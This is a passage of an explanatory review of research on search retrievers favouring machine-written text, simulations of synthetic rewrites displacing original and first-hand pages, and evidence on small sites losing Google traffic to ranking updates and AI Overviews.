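Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity-Trap* for a more specific cause, which is that retrievers give higher scores to text with low perplexity, and synthetic text has low perplexity. They had the language model Llama 2 rewrite passages at several settings of "temperature", which controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, and the retriever ANCE gave that text higher scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets, but it was calculated from averages for each temperature, which hide nearly all the variation between individual passages.

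They then estimated the effect of perplexity on relevance scores with a two-stage regression, a method from economics. The first stage predicts a passage's perplexity from its source, human or machine. The second measures how the relevance score changes with the predicted perplexity. They made 18 estimates, covering six retrievers and three datasets. Ten were statistically significant, and all ten were negative, as expected from the theory.

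The method works only if a passage's source affects its score through perplexity and in no other way. With source as the only predictor, the calculation amounts to dividing the gap in scores by the gap in perplexity:

$$\hat\beta_2=\frac{\text{mean synthetic score}-\text{mean human score}}{\text{mean synthetic perplexity}-\text{mean human perplexity}}$$

If rewriting also makes a passage shorter or changes its vocabulary, this formula counts the effects of those changes as effects of perplexity. The regression therefore expresses the source gap in units of perplexity but doesn't show that perplexity caused it.

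Many retrievers start from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Wang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that changing a passage's vector to make its words easier to predict also raises its relevance score. One assumption is that fine-tuning leaves the word-predicting part of the model intact. If this link were enough to cause source bias, unsupervised retrievers built on BERT should show the bias too. But SimCSE, one such retriever, favored human-written text on 13 of 14 datasets until Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it.

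A February 2026 study by Xion and Nejdl further weakens the case that retrievers favor synthetic text because of its lower perplexity. They took pairs of human and synthetic passages that answered the same query, measured perplexity with the retriever's own encoder, and counted how often the passage with lower perplexity also got the higher relevance score. The rate was close to the 50% expected by chance, and often below it. For Contriever on SciFact, it was 42.2%. Fine-tuning on MS MARCO made Contriever favor synthetic text, but the rate was still only 46.1%. The perplexity readings may be unreliable, because the researchers had to attach BERT's original output layer to an encoder that had changed since.

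Huang and colleagues found correlations of −0.033 to −0.021 between perplexity and relevance scores over about 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages. The correlations are statistically significant and negative, as Wang and colleagues would predict, but perplexity accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. There could still be a larger effect between two versions of one passage, because most of the variation in scores comes from what passages are about. Even a small bonus for low perplexity can decide the order when two candidates are nearly tied.

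Perplexity is probably one of several signs of polished text. The training-data explanation fits more of the evidence, because it accounts for why the same retriever's bias changes when engineers change its labels or negative examples. It also allows for effects of length and vocabulary.

Some evidence suggests that informal writing suffers most, which would matter for first-hand sources. In Cocktail's financial forum posts, human passages had an average perplexity of 31.1 and their rewrites 17.8, one of the widest gaps. The label-trained retrievers also leaned more strongly toward the rewrites there than on most datasets, at −0.161 to −0.219. On HotpotQA's encyclopedia text, the perplexity gap was about 1 and the lean was no stronger than −0.020. But the Covid research papers had a similarly small gap and one of the largest leans, so informality isn't the whole explanation.

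### Word matching and the source of the query

BM25 only matches words and has no neural network. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested it and three other word-based formulas on eight datasets that Llama 3 had rewritten. With queries written by people, BM25 favoured human text on all eight. Its scores ranged from +0.042 for scientific papers to +0.366 for community forum answers, on a measure similar to ΔNDSR that covers the top 200 results.

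They then had GPT-4 reword the queries. BM25's bias toward human-written text almost vanished on the forum answers, falling from +0.366 to +0.014. It fell from +0.346 to +0.194 on MS MARCO and turned slightly negative on three datasets. Because the formula had not changed, the bias must depend on how well the words of the query match those of the passages. The researchers measured the mismatch with KL divergence, which is zero when the two word distributions are identical. For each formula, the difference in mismatch between human and synthetic text predicted the bias almost perfectly, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.96.

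The rewrites also used a narrower range of rare words. Llama 3 tended to replace "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically". It also used fewer specialised terms, such as "noncoding", and fewer emotional words, such as "humiliated". A search for the plain or technical word that a witness used will therefore often match the witness's page better than a rewrite, for example when the rewrite has changed "culvert" to "drainage problems".

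Rewrites are an artificial test, so the researchers also used questions that people and ChatGPT had each answered from scratch. BM25 again favoured the human answers, by 0.15. Answer engines may reduce this advantage, because a language model often writes their search queries. A person might type "water came up drain Weir Lane", while the engine might search for "Weir Lane flooding causes", which is closer to the wording of the rewrites.

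### Corrections and their costs

Dai and colleagues, who first reported the bias, also proposed the first correction, an extra training constraint meant to discourage it. Later researchers have measured three other corrections in more detail.

Wang and colleagues correct the scores after training. They estimate the effect of perplexity, β₂, from 128 pairs of human and synthetic passages, and then adjust the score of every passage:

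$$\text{corrected score}=\text{score}-\hat\beta_2\times\text{perplexity}$$

Because β₂ is usually negative, the correction raises the scores of passages with high perplexity. A search engine can calculate each passage's perplexity in advance, so the correction adds little computation at search time.

Huang and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to train with balanced negatives, taken from other queries' positives as in the experiment described above. The other leaves the retriever as it is and changes the stored passage vectors. The researchers average the differences between human and synthetic vectors over 1,100 pairs, scale the result to a length of 1 to get a direction *n*, and remove that component from every passage vector *v*:

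$$v'=v-(v\cdot n)\,n$$

The table gives averages. Bias is measured as the percentage gap in NDCG among the top three results for score debiasing and as ΔNDSR@5 for the other two methods, so the bias figures are not comparable across methods.

| Correction | Tested on | Bias, before → after | Search quality (NDCG), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score debiasing (Wang and colleagues) | Six retrievers, web search | −28.5% → +6.6% | 0.735 → 0.736 |
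| Score debiasing (Wang and colleagues) | Six retrievers, Covid research | −54.1% → −24.2% | 0.615 → 0.595 |
| Score debiasing (Wang and colleagues) | Six retrievers, scientific papers | −8.4% → +19.0% | 0.128 → 0.123 |
| Balanced negatives (Huang and colleagues) | BERT retriever, 14 datasets | −0.097 → −0.023 | 0.493 → 0.475 |
| Removing one direction (Huang and colleagues) | Five retrievers, 14 datasets | −0.105 → −0.049 | Not reported |

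Score debiasing often fails to remove the bias. On scientific papers, it left four of the six retrievers with a larger bias than before, in the opposite direction. It usually lowered search quality by less than two points out of 100, though one BERT retriever lost almost eight on Covid research. Rewarding high perplexity also rewards garbled text, and a publisher of machine-written pages could raise their perplexity by turning up the model's temperature.

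Balanced negatives lowered search quality by about 4% on average, and by much more on some datasets. On a set of debate arguments, NDCG@5 fell from 0.418 to 0.350. The benefit is also smaller than it appears in the table, because leans toward human text on some datasets partly cancel out leans toward synthetic text on others in the average. The average size of the lean, ignoring its direction, fell by about half, from 0.099 to 0.050. The version that used BM25 to pick hard negatives from other queries' positives had the same average bias and slightly better search quality, at 0.478.

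Removing one direction left between 13% and 68% of the average bias, depending on the retriever. In a direct comparison on five datasets, it left 51.2% of the bias, while score debiasing left 64.5%. It also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 tests on text from a different language model, Qwen3. The missing search-quality figure matters because the removed direction overlaps with the one that separates relevant passages from others, so removing it may also discard useful information about relevance.

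All three methods act on style, so none can identify a witness. They would also penalise a resident's first-hand account if a chatbot had tidied it up, and they would help a rambling post by someone who wasn't there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that readers may find rewritten text more coherent, and make the strength of their correction adjustable.

### From the laboratory to commercial search

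These results apply most directly to developers who build their own search or RAG systems with freely available retrievers, since the researchers tested those models. For Google or Bing, they show only that a widely used training method can produce source bias. Google and Microsoft train on their own data, including click records, and outsiders don't know whether the positive examples in that data are more polished than the negative ones.

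Commercial engines combine many signals. Google, for example, uses a dense retriever, RankEmbed, alongside word matching, links and clicks. When people write the queries, a word-matching method such as BM25 could offset a dense retriever's bias toward machine-written text with its own bias toward human-written text. The studies tested the retrievers that make the first selection, but didn't follow the results through later rerankers and duplicate filters.

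The experiments also relied on dated synthetic text, mostly from Llama 2, and the bias varies with the language model that wrote the text. On SciFact, Wang and colleagues measured a bias of −15.0% for the retriever TAS-B when Llama 2 had written the rewrites and −4.9% when GPT-4 had. For coCondenser, the figures were −13.0% and +5.0%. Huang and colleagues found a bias toward synthetic text in all 25 of their tests with the newer Qwen3, but none of these studies used the leading models of 2026.

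The paired design also differs from the real web because each human passage competes with only one rewrite, which keeps its meaning. The Osierford resident's account competes with twenty rewrites that omit the culvert. That omission should help the account on a query about the culvert, but the number of rewrites should hurt it on a query about the flood. Researchers have studied the effect of the amount of synthetic text in simulations where it gradually fills a collection.

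Counts of machine-written sites don't answer the question either. He and Govindan found a smaller share of machine-dominated sites in Bing's 2025 results than among the newest sites in their archive, but a larger share than in their full sample. Without knowing which sites Bing could have returned for those queries, nobody can tell whether its ranking raised or lowered the share of machine text.

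## What happens when many rewritten copies compete with one original?

The tests of source bias compared each human text with a single rewrite, but a page on the web may compete with dozens. Yu, Kim and Kim simulated this in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) by adding synthetic articles one at a time to small pools of web pages. Once synthetic articles outnumbered the original pages two to one, about two of the top ten search results were originals. A language model's answers based on those results were about as accurate as before.

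### Ten pages against twenty rewrites

The researchers, from the South Korean search company NAVER, took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each through Google's search API. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, write twenty articles per question, each blending a random selection of the ten pages. They prompted it to act as a search-optimisation specialist and to include rare words from the originals, the words that BM25 weights most heavily.

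In each of twenty rounds, one more article per question joined the pool, a ranker picked the top ten pages, and GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from them. The researchers ran the simulation once with BM25 as the ranker and once with GPT-5-nano. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each answer agreed with the one in MS MARCO.

A neutral ranker would give the originals places in proportion to their share of the pool. After *r* rounds, that comes to:

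$$\text{neutral places}=10\times\frac{10}{10+r}$$

The table compares this with the average number of top-ten places that the originals actually held.

| Synthetic articles added | Neutral ranker | BM25 | Language-model ranker | Answer accuracy (BM25 / language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 68.2% / 68.4% |
| 5 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 69.5% / 70.2% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 69.1% / 70.9% |
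| 20 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 67.7% / 70.2% |

Under BM25, the originals lost 8.1 of their ten places. They lost 6.7 because the synthetic articles outnumbered them, and the other 1.4 because of the ranker's bias toward synthetic articles. Correcting that bias perfectly would still have left the originals with only 3.3 places.

The originals did no better in the answering model's citations. By the last round they received 13% of them under BM25 and 18% under the language-model ranker.

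### Why the answers stayed accurate

GPT-5-mini graded 67% of the synthetic articles as correct, compared with 52% of the original pages. An article that blends several pages has more chances to pick up the right answer. If the top-ranked pages were typical of the pool, the number of correct pages in the top ten would have risen from about 5.2 to 6.4 as synthetic articles replaced the originals.

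The accuracy score also doesn't distinguish between correct answers that came from an original, a rewrite or the model's training. Yu and colleagues don't report testing the model without search results, so it isn't clear how much of the 68% depended on them.

On average, about five of the ten original pages for each MS MARCO question were correct, so most answers could survive the loss of any one page. The Osierford resident's observation of the culvert began on a single page, so stable accuracy on these questions is weak evidence that a fact like that would survive.

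Yu and colleagues then repeated the simulation with false articles. A model wrote a clickbait draft without seeing the originals, and a second step replaced names and figures with plausible wrong ones. These articles got much less exposure than their share of the pool. Under BM25, they held 24% of the top ten places when they made up half the pool, and 19% when they made up two-thirds. Under the language-model ranker, their share stayed below 0.1%. The answering model almost never cited them, but answer accuracy under BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%.

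BM25 only counts words, so it can't have demoted the false articles for being false. More likely, the first set of articles contained the originals' rare words and the false ones didn't. If so, a machine-written page ranks higher mainly by resembling its source, and a close rewrite is more likely than an invented story to displace an original. The language-model ranker may have demoted the false articles for their errors, as the researchers suggest, or just for reading like clickbait.

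### How far the experiment carries over

The instruction to use the originals' distinctive keywords probably exaggerates the effect, at least under BM25. Most of the Osierford rewrites drop the distinctive word "culvert". But the researchers note that they tested only generic optimisation, and a determined publisher could do more.

GPT-5-nano wrote the articles, ranked them in one of the two runs, and used them to answer questions, and a model from the same family did the judging. Some of the preference for synthetic articles may therefore be a model's preference for its own kind of writing. That can't be the whole explanation, because BM25, a keyword-based ranking formula, similarly favored them.

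The simulation had no links, clicks or site reputations. In a commercial engine, these signals could protect a well-known newspaper from many new websites. They would help the resident less, because the resident's page has no more links than a content farm's and possibly fewer.

The researchers also didn't separate first-hand pages from the rest. Their "originals" were Google's top results, which could include encyclopedia entries, shopping guides and machine-written pages. The experiment measures how rewrites displace the pages they came from, but it can't show whether first-hand pages fare better or worse than others.

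### When the copies feed on each other

The twenty articles in that experiment all came straight from the originals. On the web, people also publish what an AI system told them, and another system may then retrieve it. Chen, He and colleagues had already simulated this loop in *Spiral of Silence* (2024), named after a theory that people keep quiet when their opinion seems unpopular.

The experiment started with a collection of human text and 200 questions from each of four public question sets. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, each wrote a 100-word background text for every question without retrieved texts, and these were added to the collection. In each later round, a retriever picked five texts per question from the collection, the models used them to write new ones, and the new texts were added too.

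The first five synthetic texts per question took between 20% and 58% of the top five places under BM25, depending on the question set, and between 81% and 86% under a dense retriever called BGE. By the tenth round, human text made up less than 10% of the top fifty results on all four sets. That last figure is less alarming than it sounds, because by then the models had written about fifty texts per question, enough to fill every place, and each text addressed that exact question. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic texts may have ranked well partly because they were more relevant.

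More troubling, they found that between the first round and the last, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results fell by 21.4% on one set and 19.4% on another, while the models' answers stayed about as accurate as before. For questions the models got right, nearly all the retrieved texts came to repeat the right answer, but for questions they got wrong, texts repeating the error pushed down the human pages that could have corrected it. Measuring only average accuracy would therefore miss the loss of human pages in the cases where readers needed them most.

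When Chen and colleagues used larger models in later rounds, the answers improved, but the share of human-written text in BM25's top five results still fell from 78% to 6% on one question set and from 87% to 19% on another. All of these models are old now.

The two studies got different results with false text. Chen and colleagues also added texts to the collection that argued for a chosen wrong answer. On two of the four question sets, the system then gave that wrong answer more often than the right one, and the effect persisted through later rounds. The answering model in the NAVER experiment ignored nearly all the false articles. That model was newer and had ten relevant web pages to choose from, so either difference could explain the result.

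Chen and colleagues tried two filters, but the share of human texts kept falling under both. The first used an AI-text detector to remove synthetic text from the top results. On one question set, it kept the human share of the top five above 30% after ten rounds, but it made answers less accurate on all four sets, perhaps because it also removed good human texts. The second filter removed texts with very similar wording. It didn't harm the answers, but it saved few of the human texts.

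### Models that retrieve their own articles

Druck and Smith (2026) tested the loop with newer models in *RAG Collapse*. They work for Graphite, the marketing agency that estimated the machine-written share of new articles. Graphite sells advice on visibility in AI search (Axios, *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*, 2026), so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Their 1,019 questions have no single right answer. "Entity" questions ask for a comparison of named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and "editorial" questions ask for advice. The researchers started with reference pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for these questions. In each round, a model used the reference pages to answer a question ten times. It then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, which the researchers call "self-authored" and which became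 references for the next round.

An entity question counts as "collapsed" when all ten answers name exactly the same things. An editorial question counts as collapsed when GPT-5.2 rates the answers in every sampled pair as saying essentially the same thing. Collapsed answers can still be correct.

The researchers compared three set-ups using GPT-5.2 Chat, with 101 entity questions and 57 editorial ones.

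| Set-up | Change to the references in each round | Rounds | Entity questions collapsed, start → end | Editorial questions collapsed, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | Self-authored articles replace every reference | 10 | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One | One self-authored article replaces one original | 20 | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search | One self-authored article joins a pool, from which the model gets the ten best-matching passages | 30 | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

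They also ran Replace One with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Gemini 3 Pro, 80% of entity questions and 69% of editorial questions ended in collapse. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 92% and 98%. A larger run of the Search set-up with GPT-5.2 gave similar results. In total, 1,216 of the 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. Collapse did not occur in a control without self-authored articles.

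In one example, the question was who the best streamers are on the video site Twitch. At first, some names appeared in all ten answers and others in only one or two. After five rounds of Replace One, every name appeared either in all the answers or in none. One streamer who had initially appeared in many answers was gone, and another had risen from half the answers to all of them.

A single self-authored article could start the process because the models cited their own articles so often. In the second round of Replace One, they cited 38.9% of the self-authored articles, 9.4% of the original pages that a detector classed as AI-generated, and 7.4% of the human-written ones. Some of that gap reflects quality, since the self-authored articles tended to answer the question more directly. When Druck and Smith compared only pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the models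 still cited 38.2% of the self-authored articles and 13.3% of the originals.

Pages therefore gained a large advantage from restating the model's own answer, but little from being machine-written. The experiment doesn't show whether the model favoured those pages because their style matched its own or because their content matched its answer. It also didn't test whether one model favours another's articles, which matters because many different models produce text for the web.

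Names that appeared in only a few of the first answers usually dropped out by the end, while names that appeared in all of them dropped out only 7% to 10% of the time. A detail from a single witness would probably be mentioned rarely at first too, though nobody has tested this with eyewitness accounts.

The simulation is harsher than the real web in some respects. Nobody published anything new by hand while it ran, and every added article answered exactly the question the model would be asked next. The simulation doesn't show that live answer engines are collapsing. Axios adds that convergence is welcome on factual questions, such as when a shop closes. That is true if the shared answer is right, but the earlier simulation shows that a loop can also converge on a wrong one.

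### Losing a fact and losing its source

Searchers can lose a fact entirely, when no page they can find contains it, or lose only its source, when they can still find the fact but not the page that first recorded it. Accuracy tests can detect the first kind of loss but not the second, and none of the three simulations tracked whether a reader could get back to a first-hand page.

Suppose a search engine has found all twenty-two pages about the Osierford flood and shows ten. With a neutral ranker, the resident's page would have a 45% chance of being shown. At the end of the NAVER simulation, each synthetic article was about twice as likely as each original to reach the top ten. With the same ratio, the resident's chance would fall to about 24%.

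Suppose two of the rewrites keep the detail about the culvert at 4:10 a.m., and an answer engine reports it correctly and cites one of them. The answer would get full marks on an accuracy test. But neither rewrite names the resident, so the reader doesn't know that a particular person saw it happen.

Live AI search engines already cite syndicated and copied versions of articles, as the Tow Center found in *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) tested four AI models with web search on 140 Canadian news articles. The answers often covered enough of the reporting that readers didn't need to visit the source, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text.

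Rewrites lose context first. The resident's times only suggest that the culvert was blocked, but a rewrite can easily state that it was. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five language models paraphrase scientific findings or rewrite them as news. The expressed certainty changed in 37.5% to 75% of the outputs, and three of the five models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When models repeatedly paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, the errors built up. One Claude model had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. A language model judged the changes in certainty, and it matched the average human opinion better than a typical human rater did.

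Rewriting also removes signs that the writer was there. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models editing student essays often cut anecdotes and examples, and changed the meaning even when asked only to fix the grammar. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that rewriting personal narratives reduced the first-person presence and turned experiences into summaries. The resident's own account might include where they were standing and how they knew the time, but the rewrite gives only the time.

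Rewrites also miss later corrections to the original. If the resident discovers that the kitchen clock was ten minutes fast and amends the page, the rewrites will still give the old time unless someone updates them. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for copies of errors that official bodies had since corrected. In a sample of web text, 60 known errors in internet standards still appeared on pages crawled more than a month after someone had reported them. The corrected wording appeared on later pages for only two of the 60. These were copies of official documents rather than machine rewrites, and an AI model did most of the checking, but in both cases correcting the source doesn't change the copies.

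Gracia also gave five models the original and corrected versions of passages from EU law. Without labels, the models picked the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each version carried its date and a label saying whether it was the correction, the four larger models picked the right one at least 99% of the time. An answer engine could probably identify the resident's correction if it retrieved the amended page with its date. If it retrieved only the rewrites, it could not detect that the time had changed.

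Readers also lose the means to check the account. Someone who found the resident's page and doubted the 4:10 could ask the resident about the clock, or look for a photograph taken that night. Comparing the rewrites can't replace these checks, because they all repeat one person's observation. To a searcher who can't see the resident's page, they may look like twenty separate confirmations, and the designers of a ranking system have to decide how much such agreement should count. If the council denied that the culvert was blocked, the people of Weir Lane would need the original account, from someone they could question.

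## Have small sites lost ground in ordinary web search?

Many small publishers have lost ground in ordinary web search. Over the two years to early 2026, their visits from search engines fell by more than half, much more than large publishers' did, and some independent sites lost nearly all their search traffic. Machine-written pages probably took only a small share of the lost visits directly. The steepest known losses began when Google changed its ranking in 2023 and 2024. The AI summaries Google now shows above many results have probably reduced clicks further.

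### Rank, clicks and income

A site's rank is its position in the results for a query. Its clicks depend on its rank, but also on how many people search and how many find what they need on the results page itself. Its income depends on clicks and on what each visit earns through advertising, subscriptions or commissions:

$$\text{income}=\text{searches}\times\text{click rate}\times\text{income per visit}$$

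A site's visitor count alone doesn't show whether it has dropped in the search rankings. Suppose people search for "Osierford flood" 1,000 times in a month, and a fifth of those searches lead to a click on the local paper's report, which ranks first. The paper gets 200 visits. If an AI summary above the results halves the click rate, the paper gets 100 visits although it still ranks first. If there is no summary but the report drops to third place, the paper might also get 100.

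Most of the evidence comes from businesses that depend on advertising or commissions. The Osierford resident's page earns nothing and never had many visitors, so the evidence on search rank matters most for it.

### Review spam in 2022 and 2023

People were complaining about Google's results before machine-written pages became common. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tested the complaint in *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), using 7,392 product-review queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They sent the queries to Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a service that passes on Google's results, and saved the top 20 pages. They first did this in August 2022, then repeated it about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023.

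Pages with affiliate links, which pay the page's owner a commission when a reader buys something, made up 29% of the results on Startpage and just over 40% on Bing and DuckDuckGo. The share was 18% on a research engine that uses BM25 to rank a fixed collection of popular pages, though that engine also returned fewer reviews, which may explain part of the difference. On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links.

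The researchers also classified the most frequent sites by hand. Of the 45 on Startpage, four were spam and seven were "review farms", which mass-produce superficial product lists. Only one was a dedicated review site that tested products properly. DuckDuckGo did worse, with 19 spam sites out of 62.

Google made eleven substantial ranking updates during the study. Spam sites often disappeared from the results after an update, but affiliate pages then gradually returned. By the end, Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start, but the ranked pages on all the engines used more repetitive vocabulary.

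Google objected that the study covered only product reviews (Fortune, 2024). The researchers chose reviews because they considered them especially vulnerable, so the results shouldn't be extended to local news or personal essays. The study also didn't compare small sites with large ones.

*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) followed Google's results from October 2023, just after the earlier study ended. On average, only 35.7% of the pages Google returned for a query that month were still in the results in March 2024. Yet three core updates (broad changes to the ranking system) and two spam updates had no large effect on the average quality of the sites in the results. The researchers warn that an average can hide changes for particular kinds of query. It can also hide a small site's loss if a larger site of similar quality takes its place.

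### Google's updates of 2023 and 2024

On 14 September 2023, Google announced an update to a system that it says identifies content of little value to people. Google's referrals to Travel Lemming, a travel site that pays local writers and bans AI text, dropped almost immediately. By May 2024, after further updates, they had fallen by more than 97%. The site's founder, Nate Hake, gives this account in Travel Lemming's *Google is Using AI to Censor Thousands of Independent Websites Like Mine* (2025), originally a letter to the US Federal Trade Commission.

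Google had told site owners that they could recover by fixing or removing unhelpful pages. Hake's team spent nearly a year and more than $100,000 revising the site, and took most of its pages out of Google's index, but the traffic didn't return. Hake concludes that the updates favoured large sites whatever their content. Google's system may instead have assessed the content and scored it poorly, but outsiders can't see the scores to check. Hake also argues that Google cleared away independent sites to make room for its own AI answers, but the evidence for that motive is mostly timing.

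Google has conceded part of the complaint. In October 2024 it invited Hake and 19 other site owners to its headquarters. People who attended told Bloomberg that Google's staff apologised and said their sites were exactly the kind of helpful content the company wanted to show. Pandu Nayak, Google's chief search scientist, said he could not guarantee that their traffic would recover. Google says the site owners it invited were not representative of the wider web. Bloomberg's report, which The Star reprinted as *Google AI search shift leaves website makers feeling ‘betrayed’*, draws on interviews with 25 publishers and people who work with them.

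Many of those publishers blame AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's language model writes at the top of results pages, but some of the losses began before Google launched them in May 2024. Morgan McBride's home-improvement site, Charleston Crafted, lost more than 70% of its Google traffic around March and April 2024, and Travel Lemming's decline began eight months before the launch. Google had been testing AI features before then, but ranking changes are the likelier cause in both cases.

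Gisele Navarro, managing editor of HouseFresh, a small site that reviews air purifiers, shared internal figures with Bloomberg. The figures suggested that more people were seeing the site's content in AI Overviews but fewer were clicking through to the site.

Google responded to the wider complaint by saying that people who want authentic, first-hand experience often prefer forum discussions and videos in addition to blogs. Forum posts can be first-hand sources, such as a Reddit post by someone who has used the same air purifier for two years. A shift from blogs to forums may therefore only move exposure from some first-hand sources to others. But an anonymous post usually gives a reader less to check than a review with a named tester and published measurements.

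Reddit gained the most from the change. Hake reports that an analyst at Sistrix, which tracks search rankings, called its rise "unprecedented". Google had agreed in February 2024 to pay Reddit $60 million a year to license its content for AI. Hake suspects that the deal and Reddit's rise are connected but has no direct evidence.

The latest ranking figures may exaggerate the shift to forums. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has served altered results pages to programs it suspects of tracking rankings. On those pages, forums and social sites replace some of the sites being tracked. Ahrefs, a tracking company, estimated that this affected 5% to 20% of the pages collected, depending on the provider.

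Small sites are also easy to mistake for spam. Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing agency Amsive, told Bloomberg that low-quality sites, including AI-generated ones, can look and feel much like independent sites. Both kinds of site often earn money the same way. Travel Lemming takes affiliate commissions, as do the review farms that Bevendorff and colleagues found. The blogger Laura Longwell complained that Google's suggested sources for beach advice near Philadelphia included a luggage-storage company and a driving school.

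### Rules on mass production and rented reputations

Google's 2024 policy on "scaled content abuse" covers pages mass-produced mainly to manipulate rankings. According to the wording quoted in *SlopShape* (2026), it applies whether people, software or both produced them, so Google doesn't prohibit machine-written text as such. *SlopShape* links this approach to the fact that detectors are unreliable on reworded AI text. A site with thousands of machine rewrites of local news could break the rule, but the evidence would come more from the pattern across the site than from its one page about Osierford.

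In March 2024, Google announced a separate policy on "site reputation abuse". Some large publishers let other companies post pages on their sites, where a list of untested products can benefit from the publisher's reputation. Google gave publishers until 5 May 2024 to stop, then enforced the rule by hand. According to Hake, Forbes was penalized but appealed and regained its rankings within a few months.

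Hake complains that small sites have no such appeal. When a Google employee penalises a site, another employee can review the decision, but when an algorithm lowers a site's score, the owner can only change the site and wait for it to be scored again. A small site that Google's system has wrongly classed as unhelpful can therefore be in a worse position than a large one that knowingly broke a rule.

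Google has since tightened enforcement. In May 2026 it extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers (Ticong, 2026, *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*). It then released two spam updates, in August and September. Reports indicate that the August update mainly affected mass-produced AI pages (Montti, 2026, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*). Google has said that it runs more spam updates because there is so much more new content, and that it uses AI to catch spam (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam*).

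The company has published a method for catching AI spam, but it is for video. In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, Mathur, Liu and colleagues look for groups of accounts that appear to share an operator, using signs such as upload timing. A language model then checks whether the accounts publish similar machine-made material. Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report in their abstract that the project removed 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups over six months.

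Search Engine Journal's *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* suggests that similar techniques could work on web text. There is no evidence that Google Search uses them, but the approach would suit small first-hand sources better than judging pages one by one. The 18 machine-written sites in He and Govindan would stand out as a group because they share one advertising account, while the resident's single site would not, even if its prose looked machine-written.

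### How much synthetic text ranks

In June 2025, Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in ten categories. It ran the English articles and list-style articles through a commercial detector made by Surfer. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* reports that people wrote 86% of them and AI wrote 14%. A similar test in 2024, with a different detector, found that AI wrote 12%.

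Graphite's earlier tests of the detector found a false-positive rate of 4.2% and a miss rate of 0.6%. Correcting for these errors, as explained earlier, gives a machine-written share of (14 − 4.2) / (99.4 − 4.2), or about 10%. If the detector missed 30% of machine-written articles, as other commercial detectors seem to have done on real websites, the share would be about 15%.

Machine-written articles were rarest at the top of the search results, where they held 7% of first places. Graphite also compared randomly chosen pairs of human and machine articles that ranked for the same search term, and the human ones tended to rank higher. Machine articles may rank lower because they are on newer sites with fewer links, so neither result shows that Google penalises machine text. Graphite's other estimate, that half of new articles are machine-written, can't be compared directly with these rankings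 to show a penalty, because Google also returns articles from before ChatGPT.

Graphite is a marketing agency, so it benefits if companies believe that cheap machine-written articles don't work. But it describes its method in reasonable detail, and the share it reports is close to what He and Govindan found in Bing's results, where 13.6% of sites were machine-dominated. They used 10,000 how-to queries taken from wikiHow titles, and about two-thirds of the queries returned at least one machine-dominated site in the top 20 results.

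A single snapshot can also mislead because machine-written pages may not keep their rankings. OMR's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform at Google Search?* (2026) describes a 16-month experiment by Search Engine Land and the software company SE Ranking in which purely machine-written pages rose quickly in Google and then fell sharply. Graphite's figures also predate the rise that Visokay and colleagues measured in the year to August 2026, so the share may be higher now.

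None of these studies counted first-hand sources. "Human-written" includes a magazine writer's summary of other people's reviews, and Graphite didn't break down its results by site size. The 86% figure therefore doesn't rule out that small sites lost most of their places to larger human-written ones.

### Clicks when Google writes the answer

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, analysed web browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025, including 68,879 distinct Google queries. About 18% of searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits to pages with an Overview,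 compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

Queries that trigger Overviews differ from other queries, and people who ask simple questions may click less anyway. The researchers adjusted for query length, for whether the query was a question or contained a noun and a verb, and for differences between users. In their model's baseline case, the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when an Overview appeared, though the gap was smaller for longer queries. They say that observational data can't show cause. They also collected the results pages in April, several weeks after most of the searches, so they may have misclassified some pages.

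Google called the method flawed, according to Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search*. The company said it still sends billions of clicks to websites every day, and that clicks from Overviews are "higher quality" because readers stay longer. Helen Havlak, publisher of the technology site The Verge, said the site's data doesn't support the claim about quality. If an Overview halves a site's clicks, each remaining visit would have to earn twice as much to make up for the loss.

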